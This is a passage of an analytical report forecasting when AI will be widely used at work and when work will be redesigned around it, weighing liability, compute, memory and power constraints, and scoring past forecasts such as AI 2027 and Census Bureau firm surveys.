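Hiring offers some evidence against the view that liability greatly slows AI adoption. More than 80% of American employers use AI somewhere in recruiting, according to court filings reported by Reuters and cited in Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026), even though it is still unclear how courts will divide liability. Lawyers also adopted AI quickly, although they are personally responsible for what they file.

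But employers may have ignored the risk because it was small. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent…*, a Reuters report in French, notes that there have been few lawsuits over these tools, perhaps because many applicants don't know that employers use them. It adds that, according to Workday, most of its customers have never used the feature that compares an applicant's skills with the job. The 80% figure could therefore include many employers that let AI do very little. Much of this adoption also happened under older insurance policies that didn't mention AI, so it can't show how firms will behave once their insurers exclude it.

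Researchers could use the new exclusions to test whether liability affects how firms use AI. Firms renew their policies at different times of year, so a study could compare AI use at firms that have just lost cover with use at similar firms whose old policies have months left. If liability matters, the firms that lost cover should cut back on high-stakes uses but keep using AI for drafts and summaries.

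Liability can also speed adoption when the rules are clear. American shops were slow to install chip card readers, which European shops had used for years. From October 2015, the card networks made shops without chip readers pay for certain kinds of fraud that banks had previously covered. Most shops had installed readers within about four years. The networks could do this because they had agreed on a standard that any shop could meet by buying a reader, and AI doesn't yet have a standard like that.

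In a December 2025 opinion piece for Fortune, Shankar Maruwada and Angela Chitkara similarly argue that Aadhaar, India's digital identity system, spread because a public authority set the standards and took on the risk, so individuals didn't have to judge its reliability themselves. Maruwada helped build Aadhaar. Many Indians needed it to receive government benefits, so clear responsibility was only one reason it spread.

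Liability should barely affect how soon half of workers use AI weekly, because people who check drafts before sending them keep most errors small. It matters more for redesigned work, where firms remove the person who would have caught the mistake. If dedicated insurance takes ten years from the 2026 exclusions to become widely available, which is a guess, employers will be able to buy it by about 2036. That is before the central estimate of the early 2040s for redesigned work, so the estimate can stay where it is. A date in the mid-2030s becomes somewhat less likely, because many employers would have to redesign their work while still carrying the risk of a shared fault themselves.

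## Check whether computing and power supply can keep up

A software company can make another copy of a spreadsheet program at almost no cost, and the program runs on the buyer's own computer. An AI model usually runs on the supplier's machines, where every answer uses chip time and electricity. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), which analyses the prospectus for the company's planned share sale. Revenue was therefore well above the cost of serving customers, but if workers used AI ten times as much, Anthropic and its rivals would need a lot more equipment unless each answer also took much less computing.

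### The supply chain and its lead times

An AI data centre needs processors, fast memory to supply them with data, a building with cooling, a grid connection, and power stations with electricity to spare. The table gives rough lead times for each.

| Link | Usual lead time | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory chips | About three years for a new factory | Severe shortage |
| Computing capacity bought from a supplier | 12 to 18 months | Demand exceeds supply at Anthropic and Microsoft |
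| Large data centre | One to two years | Record size growing quickly |
| Grid connection | Four to eight years if it needs a new transmission line | Texas has paused approvals for large sites |
| Gas power station | Three years or more | Long waits for turbines |

The time for transmission lines comes from the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) and applies to advanced economies. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. The times for memory factories and gas power stations are rougher estimates.

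Memory chips are the main constraint for now, because a shortage delays every data centre, while a crowded grid delays only those that depend on it. Power will probably become the main constraint later, since a company can build a data centre several years faster than a utility can build a transmission line. Some developers avoid waiting for the grid by generating their own electricity, as most factories with electric motors did in 1909, but they then have to wait for turbines.

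### The memory shortage

AI processors use DRAM, the type of working memory found in phones and laptops, to hold a model and the text it is processing. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that DRAM makers' revenue rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to nearly $200 billion. Shipments rose only about 4%, so nearly all the increase came from higher prices. The contract price of one common memory chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to Sözcü's *Parasını verseler de alamayacaklar* (2026).

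Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve also found that prices rose sharply for goods that data centres need, such as memory. Together with higher software prices, these increases were large enough to push up headline inflation.

Chen Ching-wen, who runs the memory company TeamGroup, expects memory shortages to be worst between late 2026 and mid-2027, and doesn't expect supply to match demand before the second half of 2028. He benefits if customers fear running out, but the market research firm TrendForce also expects little extra supply before 2028. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that the firm forecasts quarterly price rises slowing to between 0% and 5% by late 2027, in which case prices would level off but stay high.

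The biggest memory buyers, large AI and cloud companies, have protected their supply through contracts of three to five years with memory makers, according to *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026). Smaller buyers have to compete for the remaining capacity.

Chip designers can also use less memory per processor. Nvidia is reportedly considering a cut from 12 layers of memory to 8 in each stack on its Rubin Ultra processor, according to IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026). Each processor would have a third less memory, so the same supply would be enough for 50% more processors. But processors with less memory are worse at long agent runs, where the model has to keep track of a lot of text.

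### Data centres and the money behind them

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) calculates that they spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Bank of America thinks the largest cloud companies could spend $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

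These sums overstate the growth in capacity, because some of the money covers higher memory prices. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory accounts for 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and will account for 68% in 2027. The 2027 figure looks too high. Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its infrastructure spending in the third quarter went to servers and networking equipment. If that split is typical, a 68% share for memory would exceed the entire budget for servers and networking, leaving nothing for processors.

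Measures of physical capacity are more useful. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, as the largest operating AI data centre, with computing equipment that can draw about 946 megawatts. By November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) had put New Carlisle, a site Amazon built for Anthropic, ahead of it at about 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI estimates many of these figures from satellite images of cooling equipment, and about 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That makes the ranking of the two sites uncertain, but capacity is clearly growing. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

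The International Energy Agency estimated in April 2025 that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. It projected that they would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030. That increase equals about 60 gigawatts of constant use.

Amodei expects much more. He told Patel in February 2026 that the industry was building perhaps 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing that year, and that this was roughly tripling each year, to about 100 gigawatts in 2028. Three years at that pace would add at least 140 gigawatts, more than twice what the agency projected for six years. Data centres don't run at full power all the time, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The agency's projection is probably too low, because spending plans have grown a lot since it was published. Amodei's figure for 2028, which he said he worked out in his head, is probably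 too high, because work on the power supply for those sites would already have to be well under way.

### The Texas pause

Politics can stop data centres from connecting to the grid, even in Texas, which has attracted many of them. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the state's main grid. In response, the grid operator, ERCOT, paused its study of the waiting projects and stopped approving data centres of 75 megawatts or more to switch on while the pause lasts. The queue totals an estimated 474 GW (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). That is about five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met.

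Most of those projects will never be built, because developers often apply in several places for one data centre. When ERCOT sorted the queue in September, it put 66 gigawatts in its top tier and excluded 302 gigawatts from the study. Even 66 gigawatts would be a very large addition to a grid whose record peak demand is a little over 90 gigawatts.

In September Abbott also halted environmental permits for data centres. The state resumed issuing them in November, and some news reports said that Texas had lifted its freeze. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* notes that these permits don't allow data centres to connect to the grid, and it found no sign by 28 November that ERCOT had ended its own pause. ERCOT's audit reports are due on 10 December. A longer pause could follow, because Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that Gina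 Hinojosa, who becomes governor in January, promised an immediate moratorium on data centres until legislators write stricter rules.

Developers can move to other states, but those have queues too. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that in June the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered the six regional grid operators it oversees to justify or change their rules for connecting large users. The order could eventually speed up connections in their regions, though ERCOT isn't one of the six.

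### What one gigawatt can run

A gigawatt at a site like New Carlisle could run about 560,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors, a model from 2022. Nvidia's specification for a server with eight H100s gives a maximum draw of 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 kilowatts per processor. Epoch AI multiplies the power drawn by computing equipment by 1.2 to 1.4 to include cooling and other overheads. The estimate uses 1.4, which brings each processor to about 1.8 kilowatts.

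The number of tokens each processor writes per second is roughly

Fu / 2N

F is the maximum number of calculations the processor can do per second. *Largest AI Data Center*, a copy of Epoch AI's notes on its data, gives 1,979 trillion for an H100. N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and the 2 is there because the model does about two calculations per parameter. The term u is the share of F that goes into writing text, which is low because processors also have to read prompts and wait for memory.

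In 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published figures about its own service that imply u was about 4%. The largest AI companies don't reveal the size of their models, so the value of N used here, 100 billion, is a guess. With these values, each processor generates about 400 tokens a second and the whole site generates about 224 million. If a working agent generates 50 tokens a second, the site can run about 4.5 million agents at once.

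About 163 million Americans have jobs. Running one agent for each of them at the same time would take about 36 gigawatts. The table shows how this estimate changes with the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Agents at once per gigawatt | Power needed for US workers |
|---|---|---|
| As above, one agent each | 4.5 million | 36 GW |
| Processors do three times as much per watt | 13 million | 12 GW |
| The same, and models need a third of the computing | 40 million | 4 GW |
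| Original efficiency, model five times as large | 0.9 million | 182 GW |
| Original efficiency, ten agents each | 4.5 million | 364 GW |

The highest answer is about 90 times the lowest, so a forecaster can't use the example to predict a shortage or rule one out. The threefold saving in computing is about what Gundlach and colleagues attribute to one year of better algorithms. Workers could use up that saving just as fast by running several agents at once. Agents also reread far more text than DeepSeek's chatbot users sent it, so the true number per gigawatt could be several times lower.

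Ordinary chatbot use needs much less power. If every American worker asked for 50 answers of 500 tokens each during an eight-hour day, 0.6 gigawatts would be enough, even with the old processors.

Actual use gives a rough check. Google's developer interfaces for its AI models processed nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2026, more than four times as many as a year earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). On the assumptions above, writing that much text would take about 2.4 gigawatts. The true figure is lower if the count includes text the models only read, because reading takes less computing than writing.

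These sites hold only part of the world's AI computing equipment. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s by the end of 2025. Those could run about 160 million agents, roughly one for each American worker, if they did nothing else. But other countries use them too, and companies need many of them for training.

### Whether supply is limiting use now

AI and cloud companies say they don't have enough computing capacity to meet demand. Anthropic says in its prospectus that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available computing. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late with capacity, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, said, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports this alongside 48% growth in Microsoft's cloud revenue. Executives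 have a reason to blame supply, however, because weak demand would worry investors more.

Changes to usage limits give mixed evidence on whether computing supply can keep up. Musk cut the limits on SpaceXAI's agent, Grok Bot, around early November because the cost of serving it was "unsustainably high relative to revenue", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok Bot was throttled because costs were ‘unsustainably high’*. From 31 December, OpenAI will count ChatGPT conversations and coding work in Codex, its programming agent, against one shared limit on several paid plans. But it also dropped a plan to halve the limits on its most expensive subscriptions and doubled them instead, and Anthropic removed a five-hour limit from its top plan, according to ID.nl's *Zowel ChatGPT als Claude passen gebruikslimieten voor duurdere abonnementen aan*.

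Token prices have also kept falling, which would be unlikely if computing were very scarce. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT, Codex Usage Limits As Fundraising Plans Reportedly Shrink* cites Ramp data showing a 35% drop between the end of June and 20 October, though some of that could come from customers moving to cheaper models. OpenAI seems more likely to have tightened its limits to stop heavy users from costing more than they pay than because it ran out of physical capacity.

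Companies can also move computing capacity between uses. Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. At most 27% of that went on serving paying customers, while at least $5.9 billion went on training, research and the company's own use of its models. Spending half of that $5.9 billion on serving customers instead would more than double the computing available to them. Anthropic would have to give up some research, so customers would need to pay enough to make that worthwhile.

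Many employers could afford to pay more for computing if it ran short. Amodei put the cost of a gigawatt of computing at $10 billion to $15 billion a year. Divided among 4.5 million agents, that is about $2,200 to $3,300 per agent per year, far less than a salary. The figure is rough because it combines the cost of current equipment with the speed of older processors and leaves out the supplier's profit. But an employer whose agent saves a month of an accountant's time could pay several times as much, while people who use AI to make jokes or summarise articles could not. A shortage would therefore reduce low-value uses first and leave many of the uses that lead employers to redesign work.

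Efficiency gains should also help. Meta expects to make its Muse model more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, although it made that promise to worried investors. Longer agent runs counteract these gains by using more tokens. If demand for tokens grows fourfold a year, as Google's developer traffic did, and output per unit of capacity triples each year, the industry still needs a third more capacity every year.

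### Why suppliers hold back

An AI company has to order computing a year or two before its customers need it, so Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, won't buy enough for the fastest growth in demand. By early 2026, Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold in each of the previous two years. Two more years at that rate would take it from about $10 billion to $1 trillion by the end of 2027, but fivefold annual growth would take it to only $250 billion. Amodei said that even $800 billion in revenue would not save a company that had bought $1 trillion of computing a year. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) reports his warning that building too much too early could be "ruinous".

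A forecast of slow adoption can therefore cause a shortage later. Suppose AI companies expect large employers to take five years to redesign their work, and order computing to match. If employers manage it in three, they will want more capacity than exists, and suppliers will need another year or two to build it, so expecting slow adoption can help cause it. Expecting fast adoption can also help speed it up, because a supplier that builds early has to cut prices to fill its machines if customers are slow.

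Anthropic has since made much bolder commitments. Observer's *Dario Amodei's Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) cites a Reuters figure of $518 billion in computing commitments over a decade, with about 80% payable whether or not customers use the capacity. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's largest deals would cost an average of about $103 billion a year. Its annualized revenue was about $46 billion in the second quarter. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion annualized, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Revenue would have to keep growing quickly to cover those bills, and customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

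Some contracts reduce the risk to AI companies by shifting it to their suppliers. Anthropic can cancel a deal with SpaceXAI worth up to $120.5 billion on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in early 2027. If it did, SpaceXAI would be left with the equipment.

An Observer columnist who works with large businesses says many of them still use AI only for simple tasks, with a handful of agents and little of the infrastructure needed for more important work. This is one person's experience, but it fits McKinsey's finding that most organisations see no effect on profit. Investors are worried too. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in one day in October after it reported weak earnings and heavy spending, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. If investors stop funding new data centres, capacity in 2028 will be lower than today's plans imply.

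A crash wouldn't necessarily slow adoption straight away, because the data centres would still exist and their new owners could sell computing cheaply. But Alphabet expects its servers to last about six years, so employers would have only a few years of cheap capacity before somebody had to pay for replacements.

### The effect on the two milestones

The supply of computing and power shouldn't delay weekly use of AI by half of American workers, because that much use needs little capacity. Providers might restrict free services, but a worker who asks a few questions a day costs very little to serve.

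Redesigned work needs far more computing, because agents may run for hours at a time. The memory shortage could delay it by a year or so for employers that want to start in 2027 or 2028, especially small ones that can't sign long contracts. After that, suppliers have time to respond. A transmission line that takes eight years to build would be ready by about 2035 if started now, and that is the early end of the range for redesigned work. The central estimate can therefore stay in the early 2040s. Supply matters most for a much faster forecast, in which employers across the economy hand whole jobs to agents before 2030, because most of the power stations and memory factories needed would have to be under construction today.

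## Check how earlier forecasts have fared

Some forecasts of AI's progress and spread were for dates that have now passed. But in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events they call 70% likely happen.

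Large surveys of AI researchers mostly ask about distant events, so nobody can score them yet, but they show how unstable expert opinion is. Sarma and colleagues report that between 2022 and 2023, the median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The median forecast for full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines, moved from 2164 to 2116. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, but a 48-year change suggests that many respondents were guessing.

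Forecasts of capability need scoring separately from forecasts of use. A forecaster can be right about one and badly wrong about the other.

### Forecasts of capability

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published an essay predicting what AI would look like in each year to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly all of it right. Some advances came sooner than he predicted. He expected AI to beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but it did so in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't happen.

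Astral Codex Ten is the blog of Scott Alexander, another co-author of *AI 2027*, so he is a friendly judge. But Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject most of Kokotajlo's outlook, call the essay's technical predictions "eerily accurate" in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Such praise from opponents is fairly good evidence that the technical forecasts were sound. The two say the essay's predictions about social effects were mostly wrong, even in direction, and that Kokotajlo conceded this in a podcast with one of them. Those errors are weaker evidence about adoption, because propaganda can fail to persuade anyone even when many people use AI to write it.

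Other forecasters have underestimated AI capability by more. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people with strong forecasting records gave AI about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it about 9%. Two companies' systems reached that standard in July 2025.

By contrast, forecasts for 2025 were often too high. *AI 2027* predicted in April 2025 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of the year, but it reached only 74.5%. Respondents to a separate survey expected 88% by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 81%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that forecasters as a group shouldn't change their views much because of such errors. It also notes that people who expect human-level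 AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. However, someone could expect scores to rise sharply without expecting human-level AI that soon, if they think the benchmarks are a poor measure of useful work.

### How AI 2027 did in its first year

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) is the most detailed scoring of any AI scenario, and it was done by the people who wrote the scenario. For each measurable prediction, it estimates how fast reality moved relative to the scenario. The overall estimate is about 0.65 times the scenario's pace.

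That figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concern computing, so the graders averaged within each category and then across categories, which gives 0.58 to 0.66. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. METR's time horizons advanced at 0.66 times the pace predicted by the project's original graph, but that graph contained an error. They advanced at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central run of the model behind the graph.

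The predictions about use did better than the ones about benchmarks. *AI 2027* predicted that personal-assistant agents would struggle to find many users in 2025 while specialised coding agents began to change programming, and both happened. It also predicted annualised revenue of $18 billion for OpenAI, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. For 2026, it predicted that the leading company would reach $55 billion, and Anthropic had passed that by the third quarter.

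AI's speed-up of AI research has fallen well behind the forecast, partly because the forecast's starting value was wrong. The forecast came out before METR released its trial in which AI slowed experienced developers down. The AI Futures Project now thinks its estimate for early 2025 was too high, and it puts the speed-up in late 2025 at about the level it had originally estimated for the start of the year. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, someone replying for the project said the low score mostly reflects this revised view of the speed-up's level, rather than a revised view of its growth rate.

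The forecasters graded their own predictions, but they published the spreadsheet, and their score of 0.65 is unflattering. One year is too short to test the most important part of the scenario, in which AI research speeds itself up.

### Forecasts of use

The table puts the best-known forecasts of use in one form. The reasons in the last column are judgements.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Outcome | Probable reason for the miss |
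|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | AI would outperform radiologists within five or ten years, so training should stop | Mayo Clinic has 55% more radiologists | Reading scans is only part of the job |
| Waymo, 2018 | Enough cars of one model by about 2022 for a million trips a day | About 57,000 trips a day in early 2026 | Rare situations on the road |
| Elon Musk, 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | A small service from 2025 | Rare situations on the road |
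| OpenAI, plan for 2025 | A billion weekly users | Reached months late | An ambitious sales target |
| McKinsey's respondents, 2025 | 32% expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year | 14% said it had | Saving time on tasks doesn't remove whole jobs |
| Forecasters surveyed about 2025 | Combined revenue of the leading AI developers | About twice the forecast | Demand for coding tools |
| Anthropic, plan for 2026 | Tenfold yearly growth | About eightyfold, annualised, in the first quarter | Cautious planning, and demand for coding tools |

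Hinton's remark is the most famous failed forecast. He is a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI and later won a Nobel Prize in Physics. He has since withdrawn the prediction. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) reports that the Mayo Clinic, one of the leading American hospitals, uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, yet has increased its number of radiologists by more than half since he spoke. One growing hospital doesn't represent the whole country, but this is evidence against his prediction, because if AI were replacing radiologists anywhere, it should be at a hospital that uses so much of it.

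Nearly all American health systems now have AI in radiology, so Hinton was right about its use. His mistake was to assume that hospitals would need fewer doctors once a machine could read scans well. His failed forecast is evidence about how work is redesigned and doesn't count against fast adoption.

The driverless-car forecasts failed for a different reason. Forecasters mainly overestimated what the cars would be able to do, and people started using them late because the product was late. Musk told investors in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla's first paid service opened in Austin in June 2025 with a handful of cars and an employee in each one. Waymo's 2018 figure described what a fleet of up to 20,000 Jaguars could carry, so it was closer to an ambition than a forecast. The company now provides about 6% as many trips as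 that figure. Prospect attributes the delay across the industry to the number of unusual events a car has to handle, such as a box falling off the lorry ahead. Permits explain little of the delay, since Waymo could operate in Arizona under light rules.

Anthropic's growth exceeded its plan by less than it first appears. Amodei said in May 2026 that the company had planned its computing capacity for tenfold growth a year, while its annualised growth in the first quarter was about eightyfold. A rate from one good quarter rarely lasts. Between the end of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, annualised revenue rose nearly sevenfold, from about $10 billion to $67 billion. Tenfold yearly growth would have produced about a fourfold rise over that time, and eightyfold growth about a fifteenfold one. The plan was still too low, but a capacity plan is a poor guide to what a company expects, especially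 when its chief executive is as wary of overbuying as Amodei.

Sceptics have misread the data as well. After the Census Bureau's release of 20 November 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* made a strong case that business adoption was stalling. The employment-weighted share of businesses using AI had slipped by a percentage point to 11%. In a Stanford-led survey, the share of workers using AI fell from 46% in June to 37% in September, and Ramp's figure had levelled off. Daily use at work rose only from 12.1% in August 2024 to 12.6% in August 2025.

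The argument was fragile because its last comparison depended on the month chosen. Allen's tables from the same survey show daily use at 12% in November 2025, up 2.9 points on a year earlier. Year-on-year growth was 4% in August but 32% in November. Allen also found that in autumn 2025 work use had its strongest quarterly growth since the survey began. The Mint article made no dated prediction, so nobody can score it, but an investor who extended its flat line into 2026 would have been wrong.

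### What firms told the Census Bureau

The fairest test uses forecasts people made routinely, before anyone knew which would be interesting. The Census Bureau's business survey collects such forecasts, because it also asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. The bureau contacts a sample of about 1.2 million businesses in rotation, so each firm answers roughly every 12 weeks.

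The table compares four waves in which the wording stayed the same from forecast to outcome.

| Forecast made | Using AI then | Expected within six months | Using AI later | Expected rise | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 (old question) | 5.4% | 6.6% | 5.9% | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| Start of 2025 (old question) | 6% | 9% | 9% | 3 points | 3 points |
| End of 2025 (new question) | 18% | 21% | 21% | 3 points | 3 points |
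| April 2026 (new question) | 18% | 22% | 24% | 4 points | 6 points |

The first forecast comes from Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*. PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs* gives its outcome for the third quarter of 2024 and the second forecast's starting figure, 6.1% in late 2024. Allen found that use had caught up with the second forecast by the end of June 2025. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) gives the starting figures for the third forecast, and TechInformed gives the result for the second quarter of 2026. The April forecast is from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, and Esposito and Zhang report the October outcome. Fortune (2026) reported a nearly identical forecast from March, when firms expected 22.3%.

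The third result is a hit in the table, but it would be a small miss if scored in early May, when the Census Bureau's own reading was 19.8%.

One wave is missing because the survey question changed partway through it. In the last readings on the old wording, about 10% of firms used AI and 14% expected to. Six months later, about 18% said yes to the new, broader question. The 14% and 18% aren't comparable, because the new wording alone had raised the share using AI from 10% to 17.3%. If it raised expectations in the same proportion, the 14% would become about 24%, and firms would have overestimated their use by six points instead of underestimating it by four. This conversion is crude, because firms may already have been counting minor uses in their plans, so it is safest to leave the wave out.

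Highfill and Samuels ran a fuller version of this test for the US Bureau of Economic Analysis in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*. They found that AI spread more slowly than firms expected at first, then briefly faster, and lately at close to the expected pace. The Bureau's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports that firms' predictions were on average within 2 percentage points of actual use, with large differences between industries.

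A two-point error is large when the changes firms were predicting were only one to four points. A better test is whether their forecasts were closer than an assumption of no change. The forecasts were much closer in three of the four waves, but in February 2024 they missed by 0.7 points, while assuming no change would have missed by 0.5. More impressively, EIG reports that expectations began climbing in August 2024, while actual use was still on its old trend, and that use sped up about six months later, a change that an analyst fitting a curve to past use would have missed.

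Highfill and Samuels interpret the improvement as a learning curve, in which firms get better at judging what they can do with AI, but they say a longer series would have to confirm this. The 2026 result counts against it, because firms underestimated the rise by a third after they had supposedly learned. The questions have also covered only about six separate half-years, and the change of wording spoiled the data for one of them.

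The national total can also be accurate even when individual firms' forecasts are wrong. If four firms in a hundred wrongly expect to adopt AI and four others adopt it without having planned to, the errors cancel out. The survey's response rate fell from about 16% in its first AI wave to around 10% in the winter of 2025–26, and firms that don't respond may have different plans from those that do.

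Firms were much worse at foreseeing what AI would do for them. Highfill and Samuels compared the reasons businesses gave for using AI in 2016–2018 with what later happened in their industries. According to TechInformed, industries where firms wanted to automate labour showed no significant relative fall in labour's contribution to growth, though they used more capital. Productivity grew faster where firms had wanted to expand what they sold. This is weak evidence, because the industry data are coarse and the AI of those years was very different. But it is consistent with Hinton's mistaken forecast and the McKinsey survey, where people also expected AI to reduce staffing more than it did.

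### Whether the misses form a pattern

The cases only partly support the conclusion that forecasters underestimate capability and the use of software tools but overestimate use in regulated work.

Forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics and Diplomacy, but overestimated its progress on the software benchmark and in driverless cars. The direction of the error seems to depend on who was forecasting and when. Those who overestimated progress in 2025 had already seen several years of rapid gains and expected more.

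Apart from finance, the evidence on regulated work is limited to radiology and driving, and neither shows regulation holding back a finished product. Finance is heavily regulated, yet TechInformed reports that finance firms reported more growth in AI use by the second quarter of 2026 than they had expected in late 2025. EIG puts the standard error of such industry figures at 1 to 3 points, so the difference could be partly noise.

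The best-supported pattern is that forecasters underestimated demand for software tools, as shown by developers' revenue and the latest Census wave. But OpenAI reached a billion users later than forecast. The revenue cases also count as roughly one observation, because they all reflect the same surge in spending on a few companies' models. If forecasters were equally likely to guess too high or too low, two independent forecasts would miss in the same direction half the time by chance, and three would do so a quarter of the time.

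These cases are also a biased sample. People still quote Hinton's remark because it failed so plainly. Suppose 500 prominent people made forecasts about AI in 2016 and 25 of them were far too optimistic. A writer could fill a long table with those 25 and give the impression that experts are always too optimistic, and another writer could give the opposite impression by listing only forecasts that were too pessimistic.

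Commercial interest affects the sample too. Musk was selling cars and OpenAI was raising money, so both gained from a bold prediction whether or not it came true. Forecasts are more informative when the forecaster has something to lose by making them. One reason to take Census answers seriously is that a bakery, for example, gains nothing by exaggerating its plans on a government form.

Many forecasts can't be scored. *2025 in AI predictions* reviews Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and can only call it mostly false because AI is far better than people at some things and worse at others. It also covers a forecast that was clear enough to score, which gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem (one of a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics) in 2025. None did, but a single miss doesn't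 show that 60% was the wrong probability.

The slow view is also hard to score because its proponents make few checkable claims. When the *AI 2027* team asks Narayanan and Kapoor what the world will look like in 2027, the two answer that it will look much like 2025. They decline to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think such scenarios make sense only within their opponents' view of AI. This position is defensible, but it means that nearly all the checkable claims, and therefore nearly all the recorded misses, come from proponents of the fast view.

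### Corrections to apply

A forecaster should start by estimating separate dates for when AI can do a task, when people use it for that task, and when they redesign work around it. Hinton would have done quite well if he had forecast only that most hospitals would use AI to help read scans. Forecasters should estimate the starting value as carefully as the trend, since much of the error in *AI 2027*'s forecast of research speed came from misjudging the present. They should change an estimate very little after one flat or spectacular quarter.

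The Census waves also give a rough guide to how wide a short-range forecast should be. The actual rise was between 0.4 and 1.5 times the expected one. At the recent pace, the first milestone, weekly use of AI at work, would be reached in early 2028. If that pace proves wrong by the same factors, the date falls between mid-2027 and the second half of 2030. This range is only approximate because it applies a result about firms over six months to workers over several years. It justifies moving the early end of the forecast from early 2028 to mid-2027. The late end should stay at 2033, because all four waves came from a period of growth and can't show how accurate forecasts would be during a stall like the internet's.

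Almost no forecasts about redesigned work can be scored. The closest cases are Hinton's remark and the McKinsey respondents' staffing forecasts, and both predicted faster change than occurred. That is a small reason not to move the central estimate earlier than the early 2040s whenever a new model does well. It is also a reason to keep the range wide, since nobody has yet shown they can forecast this kind of change even a year ahead.

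## Combine the steps into an estimate

Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to adjust patients' drug doses. A reliable product is two years away, and a regulator will take three more years to approve it. The hospital needs four years to clean up its records, and insurers need five to offer suitable cover, but both can start now. Once everything is ready, retraining staff takes two years. With these invented numbers, the hospital needs

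max(2 + 3, 4, 5) + 2 = 7 years

where "max" means the largest number in the brackets. Adding up every delay would give 16 years. The product and the approval do add up, because a regulator can't review a product that doesn't exist. The records and the insurance run in parallel with them, like some of the steps in the insurer's 18-month redesign, so the slowest of the three routes sets the pace.

When delays run in parallel and their lengths are uncertain, a forecaster who uses the longest central estimate as the total delay will usually be too optimistic. Suppose three delays each have a 50% chance of ending within five years. The chance that all three end by then is 12.5% if they are independent and 50% if they always end together. The real figure is probably in between, since a cheap and reliable model would shorten several delays at once.

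### The delays to redesigned work

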